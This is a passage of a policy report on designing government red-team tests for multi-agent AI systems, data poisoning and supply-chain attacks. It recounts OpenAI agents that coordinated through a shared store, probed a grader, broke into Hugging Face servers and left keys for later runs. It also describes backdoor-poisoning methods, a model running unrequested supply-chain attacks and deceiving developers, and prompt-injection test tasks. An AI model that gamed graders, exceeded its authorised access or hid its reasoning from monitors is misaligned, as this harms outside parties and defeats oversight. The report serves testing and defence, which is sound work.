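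On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent discovered that it could use a specially built dataset to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack, and about 700 took part in all. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on one Hugging Face machine, the agents had administrator-level control across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

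Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July, when an alert about its own systems prompted an investigation. It linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, its staff traced unusual network activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but decided the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, closed the flaw and restarted its cyber tests two days later. It admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognise the messages' significance.

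METR's report is a valuable check on OpenAI's, but it is not fully independent of it. OpenAI supplied the data, chose the dates METR could examine and could remove confidential details, although METR says any important removals are marked. METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and expects there are more. The counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why agents joined.

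### What a single-agent test would have missed

Careful tests of a single agent could have revealed part of the problem, which is that hard or impossible tasks and long reasoning budgets encourage cheating. On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not open some files tried on its own to break through the network restrictions. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them to reason for longer. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% came from the 198 ExploitGym tasks (out of 898) that no model has solved.

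Testing each agent alone could not have shown what would happen once the agents interacted. For example, the agents were trying to find out how the grader worked, but the grader ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Agents that were about to finish therefore left scripts that would report to the board when grading began, and one of these scripts revealed the start of the grader's command. An agent working alone could not have used this method, because it would no longer have been running when the information arrived.

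Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Agents with plenty of budget left recruited others that had little, sometimes pressuring them considerably. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. But it adds that the agents never found a general way to cheat during the period it studied, and that some of their coordination may have distracted them.

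A single-agent test normally assumes that each run starts from a clean state. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found code and secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control. The second model's results therefore depended partly on what the first had done. In the same month, AISI's agents left login details for later runs, and METR notes that improvised message boards have appeared in other companies' incidents too.

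### A test design for a government team

A government team could test for such failures in five steps, inside a sealed simulation. The numbers below are illustrative.

**The first step is to build the group.** The team might simulate a small software company with 20 agents: one assigns the work, 15 write code, three review it and one can release the finished product. The agents have an official task board and a shared software store, and none may contact anyone outside the company. The team then lists every place where one agent could leave something for another, including folder names, caches, logs and shared accounts. Majumdar and colleagues advise red teams to ask at the design stage how components might interact in unexpected ways, and asking this at OpenAI would have drawn attention to Artifactory. One version of the test should include a few tasks the team knows are impossible.

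**Step 2: run the baselines.** Each agent first does its job alone, with the same tools and instructions. If agents break a rule in 1% of these runs, fewer than 2% of groups of 20 should contain two or more offenders, provided the agents act independently. The team then connects the agents and compares the results with this prediction. It also needs a second baseline, in which one agent receives as much computing as the whole group, to tell whether the group achieved more by cooperating or just by using more computing.

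**The third step is to add one faulty or hostile agent.** A faulty agent might repeat a false claim, such as that the reviewers reject all honest work. The mistaken belief about ExploitGym's grader shows how much damage such an error can do. A hostile agent might ask the others for passwords or persuade a reviewer to skip a check. The team should try the agent in an ordinary role and then as the coordinator. On OpenAI's board, one coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

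**Step 4 is to measure spread, detection time and harm.** Spread is how many agents copy a forbidden action and how quickly. Epidemiologists use a similar measure for disease. If each offender draws in more than one other on average, the behaviour will grow until something stops it. Detection time should run from the first forbidden action until someone ends the test, because at OpenAI a run continued after an alarm sounded on 27 June. To measure harm, the team counts the simulated accounts, machines and private files that the agents reached, giving more weight to serious cases.

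**Step 5: repeat with agents from different developers.** The team runs the test with agents from one company, then with agents from another, and then with a mixture. If the mixed group does worse than both single-company groups, the models are incompatible in a way that neither developer could have found alone.

Each step needs different access:

| Step | Access the team needs |
|---|---|
| Build the group | Details from companies of the multi-agent systems they use; high limits on usage |
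| Run the baselines | The exact version of each model, its standard instructions and its written reasoning |
| Add a faulty or hostile agent | None for a scripted agent; a helpful-only model or fine-tuning for one that can improvise |
| Measure the results | Complete logs with a time for every action, stored where the agents cannot reach them |
| Mix developers | Permission from every developer, and a rule on who may read the transcripts |

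METR's experience shows why the logs and the usage limits matter. Its transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, although METR found only small trials of the technique. To get through the material, it needed OpenAI to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

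Permission to test different developers' models together may be the hardest to get. A company that lets a government test its model has not necessarily agreed to let a rival's model exchange messages with it, and the transcripts could reveal how each model works. A red-team body could keep the complete record and show each developer only its own model's part.

Because agents in the same group influence each other, the team should count groups, not agents, when it estimates the uncertainty of its results. Survey statisticians correct for this dependence by dividing the total number of agents by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how alike its members' results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten groups of 20 and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 200 agents provide only about as much information as 19 independent ones.

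### Choosing a configuration

A critic could object that no standard multi-agent system exists, so testers can infer little about one arrangement of 20 agents from a result for another. The arrangement does matter. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared 180 configurations and found that coordination greatly improved performance on tasks that agents could divide up, but worsened it on tasks whose steps had to happen in order.

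Their work also suggests that the differences follow a pattern, since their model correctly predicted the best configuration for 87% of unseen tasks. They studied performance, and safety may not follow the same pattern. A body could still choose three or four reference configurations based on widely used products, publish them and keep them fixed from year to year. It would report results only for those configurations, much as a car safety agency reports results for particular crash tests.

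Systems whose agents are supposed to be isolated are also worth testing. Nobody at OpenAI had designed the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident to cooperate. A team can easily test for this by placing a harmless message in each shared service and checking whether any other agent finds it.

Safeguards are part of the configuration too. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. These were preliminary experiments by the company itself, but they are a good reason to test both groups of models and single models with and without those protections.

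However, even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough for a large group. If it reduced each agent's failure rate from 1% to 0.01%, a group of 1,200 independent agents would still have an 11% chance of at least one failure. One agent's discovery can also spread to the rest.

### Assigning blame

When an agent does something harmful after receiving a request that came through three others, it is hard to tell which of them caused the harm. Even the person who set up the group may not know. A government team can narrow down the cause by rerunning the scenario with one change, such as removing the coordinator, closing the message board, or giving each agent its own login. If closing the board prevents the attack and removing the coordinator does not, the operator knows to fix the board first. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the team needs to test each change many times.

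These experiments cannot explain how a model acquired its tendencies, which only the developer's training records can show. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that some agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, which had reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

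METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months. A red-team body can publish a useful result sooner by reporting which change to the system stopped the harm and leaving questions about training to an investigation with deeper access.

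### Keeping the cost down

A team that runs 30 groups and sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 10% of groups. With 20 agents in each group, this takes 600 agent runs for each version of the test. AISI's published costs suggested an upper estimate of about $120 per run on its cyber range, so each version would cost about $72,000. The design above has five versions: agents alone, one agent with the group's computing budget, a normal group, a group with a faulty agent and a group with a hostile one. Running all five on one developer's model would cost about $360,000, or 3.6% of CAISI's $10 million annual budget.

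With 80 agents per group, the same plan would cost about $1.4 million if each agent used no more tokens than before. Each agent would probably use more, because it would have more messages to read. If every agent posts ten messages and reads everyone else's, a group of 20 reads 3,800 messages in total and a group of 80 reads 63,200. Groups of 1,200 are too expensive for a routine test.

Analysis adds to the cost of testing. METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. A government body should budget for such analysis itself.

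A sensible team would start with groups of five, which would cut the cost from $360,000 to about $90,000, and move to larger groups only if connected agents behaved differently from isolated ones. Some behaviour may appear only in large groups, so the team could occasionally run one large group without trying to estimate a rate from it.

### Published government tests

It is unconfirmed whether any government body has published a test of this kind. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, and called for testing groups of systems for dangerous capabilities. Later that year, institutes from several governments ran a joint exercise on agents. AISI neither planned nor set out to measure the cooperation between agents in its July incident.

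AISI could turn that accident into a first test by running its simulation of the exercise with and without an account the agents can share, and counting how many agents go out of bounds in each case.

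## Extending the tests to supply chains

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target relies on, such as a software package, a dataset or a supplier. For a government red-team body, "supply-chain testing" can mean three jobs. It can test whether someone could corrupt an AI system through its data, model files, tools or suppliers. It can test whether an agent will attack software that other people depend on. Or it can check an outside developer's model before a public body starts to use it.

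| Task | Target | Access the testers need | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption test | Everything that goes into the AI system, including data and contractors | A copy of the developer's data pipeline, its training records, and consent from suppliers | The developer catches nearly all the planted flaws and raises few false alarms |
| Agent-attack test | An agent that could reach its goal by attacking other people's software | The model with and without safeguards, complete logs, and a sealed simulation | No attempted attack in several hundred runs, including runs with a very hard task |
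| Screening before public use | A finished model that an agency wants to use | The exact version the agency will run, with the agency's own tools and typical documents | No unexplained change in behaviour on the agency's work, and limits on use that would contain a flaw the tests missed |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model trained on clean data may still attack a software project to finish a task, and a corrupted model may behave well until its input contains the phrase that triggers the bad behavior. A mandate that just mentions "supply chains" lets testers run only the easiest of the three tests and report that they have covered the subject.

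### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with 100, 250 or 500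 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, repeating every combination three times.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, and with 100 it did not work. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

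420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share about 22 times larger, but the attack was no more effective there. An earlier study assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, far more than one person could plant unnoticed.

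The backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during training. They got a similar result with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

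Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training run survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. In a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", hidden behaviour survived safety training, but those researchers had added it after the main training run. The 2025 study therefore shows that planting a backdoor may take very little data, but not that anyone can plant a useful one in a finished commercial model.

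One reported case comes closer to that. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get past R1's safeguards. R1 was a finished product, so if this account is right, the planted text's effect survived the whole training process.

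Banerjee and Aarne also distinguish between kinds of corruption, which helps a team decide what to look for. Sabotage makes a model less capable, and ordinary benchmarks can usually detect it. Political bias is also fairly easy to find. A "secret loyalty", where a model works for an attacker across many situations without a trigger, would be much harder to detect, but Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the abilities it requires. Backdoors are already feasible and hard to find, so a new testing programme should probably start with them.

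### How to run a corruption test

Reading the training data is not a practical way to find the poisoned documents. The 260-billion-token dataset would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones. A reviewer would have to read about 1.85 million documents chosen at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. At one document a minute, this would take one person about 18 years, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

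A red team can plant marked documents at the point where data enters the developer's pipeline and count how many get through the filters. Suppose 100 surviving documents are too few to create a backdoor, as in the 2025 study. The filters must then remove at least 99% of the planted documents if an attacker plants 10,000, and at least 99.9% if the attacker plants 100,000. The threshold may differ for other kinds of backdoor, so testers should report the survival rate as well as a pass or fail.

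The team should plant these documents in a private copy of the pipeline. Documents on public websites could end up in the training data of companies that never agreed to a test, and nobody could reliably remove them. AISI's agents involved outsiders without their consent in July 2026, and a poisoning exercise on the open web would deliberately repeat that mistake.

A blind trial can test the developer's ability to find a backdoor after training. For example, the red team could fine-tune 20 copies of a small model, put backdoors in ten of them, and ask the developer's auditors to identify those ten. Finding at least nine would be a reasonable pass mark, since someone guessing at random would do that well only about once in 1,800 attempts. AISI used this format in 2025, when it ran an "auditing game" to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

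An attacker might get in through data, or by taking over the browsers, plug-ins or ordinary software that an agent depends on. Burges Salmon, a law firm, summarises a CAISI test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in which the testers combined conventional software flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. Under certain conditions, they could take control of a user's session and impersonate the user, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testing the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security review might not have covered the hijacking, so a team needs expertise in both AI models and software security.

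### The proposal for a $250 million pilot

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a plan for corruption tests on a much larger scale. It proposes an AI Security Office, which the Defense and Commerce departments would set up together. The office's red teams would test how leading developers select their training data and what they do to a model after the main training run, and would try to break into the developers' systems. Blue teams, the defenders, would try to detect the poisoning and advise the developers on security.

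The model for the pilot is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which an American government red team probed military networks and civilian infrastructure. It exposed poor coordination and weak points in the networks, and led the government to create a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

Miyazono sets out a 180-day schedule:

- By day 30, the office has its director and $250 million.
- On day 60, it awards 14 contracts of $10 million to red and blue teams, and three of $15 million for secure computing facilities. The poisoning tests begin.
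- On day 150, the teams hold a pre-scheduled exercise and complete classified surveys of known attacks and defences.
- On day 180, the red team demonstrates data poisoning on released models, and the office publishes declassified summaries of the surveys.

The contracts total $185 million, which leaves $65 million for the office and everything else. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff because outside companies, laboratories and research groups would do most of the work.

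The plan puts attackers and defenders in the same programme, so each new attack can improve a defence. It also covers stages of development that testers of a finished model never see. But the schedule looks too short. Between day 60 and day 180, a developer would have to collect the planted text, train a model on it and release that model. This might be possible with fine-tuning data, but it would take luck with a large training run planned months earlier.

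The measures of success are also vague. Miyazono would judge the pilot partly by how well the poisoning works, but a high success rate would mean both that the red team did well and that the developers' defences failed. Before the tests, the office should decide what survival rate is acceptable and how quickly a developer must find a backdoor.

He overstates the problem when he argues for the money partly on the grounds that nobody knows how to detect, prevent or mitigate such attacks. In the 2025 study, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne describe four lines of defence: securing the developer's computers, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use. They call all four significantly underdeveloped, which is reason enough to fund tests of them.

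The pilot would cost 25 times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, also from the Institute for Progress, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The pilot's budget would fund CAISI at that level for almost three years. Miyazono doubts that CAISI's remit is flexible enough for this work, but Congress or the Commerce Department could change it. A new office would also compete with CAISI for the same few specialists.

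Banerjee and Aarne suggest a different division of labour, in which teams from the intelligence agencies would attack the developers' infrastructure and private machine-learning security companies would try to poison the models. A government could try this on a smaller scale. It is unconfirmed whether the US government has funded either proposal.

### Agents that attack other people's software

In July 2026, an agent in an AISI test tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. AISI later built a simulation to test whether other models would do something similar. It ran the simulation on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, and published the results on 28 September. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers for the test, which could not affect any live system.

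Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. Astra created fake identities, deceived simulated developers and argued against accurate security reviews. Even when stricter instructions limited the exercise to a list of local systems, it occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra sometimes justified an attack by claiming it was harmless or that no rule prohibited it.

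The percentages for Astra and Sol match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the actual counts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's true rate in this scenario could still be anywhere from about 18 to 43%. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, zero attacks would rule out only a rate above about 6%, so it might be no safer than Sol.

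Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The vague reply may have raised Astra's attack rate, although many busy managers would answer similarly. A future test should compare this reply with a clear refusal and with no reply. An attack after a clear refusal would be much more worrying.

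### Why OpenAI reports different figures

OpenAI's own results rank the two models in the opposite order. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model will go beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its risks, also reports a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work.

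| Test | What it counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour | Comparison level | About half as many |
| AISI's simulation | Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Sol's rate was far lower in AISI's test than in OpenAI's, while Astra's was far higher. A harder AISI test can't explain this alone, because it should have raised the rate for both models.

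Part of the difference may arise because the testers counted completed attacks, which require a model to be both willing and able. Sol is much less capable than Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Sol may therefore have been willing to attack in more than 6.3% of runs but unable to finish. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

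OpenAI based its scope test on the Hugging Face incident. If it also used lessons from that incident in training, Astra may have learned to avoid that particular failure without learning to respect limits in general. In a 9 September revision to the system card, OpenAI clarified how the test relates to training and warned that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

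A model may also behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. This could raise or lower the rate. Astra might have attacked because it thought nothing was real, or held back because it suspected a test.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but "0%" is a poor summary of how Astra behaves. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary by a software security company, points out that the system card describes independent tests in which Astra attempted such attacks, but the launch announcement omits those tests. A government body should ask the developer for both the model and the developer's own tests. It could then run both sets of scenarios under the same conditions to see which difference between them affects the results.

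### What an agent-attack test should require

The pass criterion should count attempted attacks as well as completed ones, since an attack that fails with this year's model may succeed with next year's. It should also be based on the agent's actions, not its written reasoning, because OpenAI reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

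About 300 runs without an attack would rule out an attack rate above 1%. On AISI's hardened range, the median run cost $429 for Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If a supply-chain simulation cost about the same per run, 300 runs would cost between $50,000 and $130,000. The body should repeat the test with the developer's normal safeguards switched on. AISI notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so the rate in the finished product could be far lower than 29.2%.

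Building the simulation takes more care than running it. AISI's hardened range had a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than intended. A similar mistake in a supply-chain test could make an attack look easier than it would be, or make an innocent action look like an attack. AISI concedes that a test based on past incidents cannot find entirely new kinds of failure. Some runs should therefore have no obvious opportunity for an attack, and staff should read the transcripts to see what the agent tries.

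### Screening models before public bodies use them

Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. An agency often needs to know within weeks whether it can safely use a particular model, and a general capability report does not establish that. For example, AISI and CAISI's joint report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 assessed its cyber capabilities, not whether a tax office could safely use it.

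Prompting a model cannot show that it has no backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are 8 million billion possible sequences, and testing a million per second would take about 250 years. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, so that the backdoor stays hidden during the developer's own tests. For example, one trigger could be a sign that the software is American, and the other could be the name of a particular company or a government-related phrase.

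An agency does have the advantage of knowing what its own work looks like. An attacker who wants to harm a tax office may choose a trigger that occurs in tax files. The testers should therefore give the model realistic documents, run the same tasks with names and other identifying details replaced, and compare the results. Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If a coding model normally leaves a security flaw in 10% of its programs and a backdoor raises this to 15%, the team would need nearly 700 programs written with each set of documents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

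The access the red team needs depends on how the agency gets the model. If the agency downloads an open-weight model, it can record a digital fingerprint of the files and check that the version it runs is the one the team tested. If it uses a model on the developer's servers, the contract should require notice before any change and enough time to retest. In both cases, the agency should limit what the model can reach and have someone check its important outputs, because a clean test cannot rule out a well-hidden trigger.

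Screening only foreign models would leave a large gap. In the DeepSeek case, an outsider with no apparent connection to the company planted the text, and anyone could do the same to an American developer that trains on public code. Knowing a model's country of origin may help evaluators judge its developer's motives, but it is little help in working out who else has tampered with the data. The agency should run the same technical checks on every model that would do sensitive work.

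### Why access to the model is not enough

An agent-attack test needs little more than the access AISI already negotiates. Screening needs cooperation from the agency and sometimes from the developer. A corruption test needs much more access because it depends on records of which data the developer used, where it came from, which filters it passed through and when the model was trained on it. It is unconfirmed whether CAISI's agreements with developers cover these records.

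Government red-team bodies are not guaranteed access even to finished models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the first time Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. A company that can refuse to share a finished model can more easily refuse to share its training data, which may contain trade secrets, personal information and material involved in lawsuits.

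The developer also cannot consent to testing on behalf of its suppliers. Its data may come from contractors and publishers, its software from volunteers, and its computing from a cloud company. None of them has signed an agreement with the government testers, and breaking into a supplier's systems without permission is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. European law does not fully solve this problem. The Commission can demand information from the company that provides a model, but a supplier may hold the relevant records.

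Timing is another obstacle, because pre-deployment testing usually begins when the model is nearly finished and any poisoned data is already in it. To examine the data filters, testers have to start before the main training run, when the developer may not yet know whether it will release the model.

When a government buys an AI system, the contract could require the developer to keep training records, let cleared testers inspect them, and obtain the same commitment from its most important suppliers. Small suppliers may refuse, and volunteers who maintain free software have no obligation to the government. Testers could still examine copies of the volunteers' software in a sealed environment and report any flaws privately.

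### Audits and provenance rules

An audit of suppliers could check, for example, who is allowed to change a dataset. Auditors can visit far more suppliers than a red team can attack. If a developer had 200 suppliers and the government could red-team five a year, testing them all would take 40 years. But an audit can easily become a review of paperwork, and a supplier that follows every procedure may still unknowingly pass on poisoned text.

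Provenance rules require developers to record where their data came from and what happened to it. After an attack, investigators can use these records to trace the suspect documents and find out which other models used them. The records are less useful for preventing an attack. In the DeepSeek case, an accurate record would have shown that the text came from a public code repository, which is an ordinary source.

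A government test can show whether audits and records work against someone trying to beat them, but it is expensive and covers only a few companies at a time. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce the necessary defences. Besides red-team exercises, they recommend voluntary technical guidance from NIST and a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about threats.

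Provenance records should come first, because both auditors and red teams need them. Audits can then cover most suppliers, while the government attacks a small sample, including some suppliers that auditors have just approved. If planted documents get past the approved suppliers, the government will know both that one dataset is unsafe and that the audit standard is too weak.

A body that cannot yet get training records can still run agent-attack tests and screen the models its own government uses. It should call this work agent-attack testing and model screening, because neither tests whether a developer would notice 250 poisoned documents in its training data.

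## Running exercises across borders

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal and accessed files. Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters report. Because the developer and the victim were in different countries, neither government could have prepared for the whole incident alone.

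Governments can work together in three ways. Two red-team bodies can test the same model, many bodies can run the same protocol, or several governments can rehearse their response to an incident that crosses borders.

| Form | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two bodies test one model | Whether a second team confirms or adds to the first team's findings | Whether the findings hold in other languages and settings |
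| Many bodies run one protocol | Whether a result holds across languages and testers | The most that a skilled attacker could achieve |
| Governments rehearse an incident | How quickly countries warn each other, stop the agent and repair the damage | How likely such an incident is |

### Two bodies testing one model

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together, share access to them and exchange staff, according to AISI's announcement. Later that year they ran what NIST called joint pre-deployment tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the reports in November and December. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude report also covered safeguards. Each institute mostly ran its own tests, so they came closer to dividing the work than to repeating each other's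 experiments.

Dividing the work lets two teams test more, but neither checks the other's results. Suppose two teams look for the same weakness and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. But teams that share software and ideas tend to miss the same things. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both will miss it about 20% of the time. Two bodies that want to check each other's results should therefore choose a few questions that both will test, and keep their methods to themselves until each has finished a first attempt.

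The best recent example is the July 2026 test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The timing was useful because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

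The two bodies used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model receives a software vulnerability and must build a complete working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, making Kimi K3 the strongest open-weight model on these tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

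AISI and CAISI probably worked this quickly because the model was already available and they tested only its cyber capabilities. A joint test of an unreleased model takes longer to arrange, since the developer has to trust two governments and agree on what each may tell the other.

Involving a second government also makes a politically awkward finding more credible. When an American agency calls a Chinese model weak and poorly protected, people may suspect it of helping American companies. Britain's participation reduces that suspicion a little, though Britain is a close ally and also depends on American models. A partner with less at stake, such as Singapore or Kenya, would make the finding more credible, especially if the same group tested American models in the same way.

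### Running one protocol in many countries

In a joint testing exercise, bodies from several countries run a test together using a shared protocol. The international network for AI measurement has held three. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant.

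Singapore led the work on fraud and the leakage of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The organisers cared more about learning how to test agents than about the scores. The fraud and leakage tests used three kinds of task:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent opens contains hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent should do the user's task and ignore the instructions.
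- A user makes a harmless request that is vague or risky, such as asking the agent to post a file of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask what to do. Only the leakage tests included tasks of this kind.

The team took most of the tasks from public benchmarks and reworded those written as questions for chatbots, for example from "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks. There were 79 tasks for each risk, or 158 in all, and the participants translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

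Two unnamed models acted as agents, one large and closed, the other smaller and open-weight. If both attempted every task in all nine languages, they produced 2,844 transcripts. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people then checked the transcripts. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 53 hours per language, so a country that joins such an exercise has to commit both computing and staff who speak the language.

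### Lessons on method

The team wrote imitation tools for the agents by hand. A tool for sending money, for example, returned a realistic reply without sending any. This kept the tests from affecting outsiders but made them somewhat less realistic. Some of the original benchmarks had used a language model to imitate the tools, but its replies varied from run to run, which would have made it harder to compare languages.

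The tools were harder to translate than the tasks. Programmers in many countries write parts of their code in English, so a fully translated tool would be unlike those that agents use in practice. The participants agreed to follow normal coding practice among speakers of each language as far as they could. Native speakers checked the translations, which were done partly by people and partly by machine.

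The previous exercise used one judge model, and this one used two so that the team could compare them. One officially supports only English, so including it helps show what happens when a body relies on an automated judge in an unsupported language.

Seah and colleagues measure a judge by its discrepancy rate, the share of transcripts on which it disagrees with the human checkers. A bad judge can still have a low discrepancy rate. If the human checkers pass 80% of the transcripts, a judge that passes everything disagrees with them on only 20%, yet it catches no unsafe behaviour. Future reports should give the rates of missed failures and false alarms separately.

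The pass rate has a similar problem. The team divided passes by all tasks, including those where a technical fault made it impossible to judge the agent. Suppose an agent passes 70% of the tasks that can be judged in both French and Telugu, but faults spoil 10% of the Telugu tasks. Its Telugu pass rate falls to 63%, so it looks less safe in Telugu even though the faults account for the whole difference.

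An agent can fail without being dangerous, either by refusing a harmless task or, in the vague or risky tasks, by not knowing how to use a tool. An agent that refused everything would pass every openly malicious task and fail most of the others. To compare safety across countries, a body needs separate figures for harmful actions, needless refusals and technical incompetence.

Small differences between languages may also be due to chance. With 158 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Comparing two languages task by task is more precise than comparing their average pass rates.

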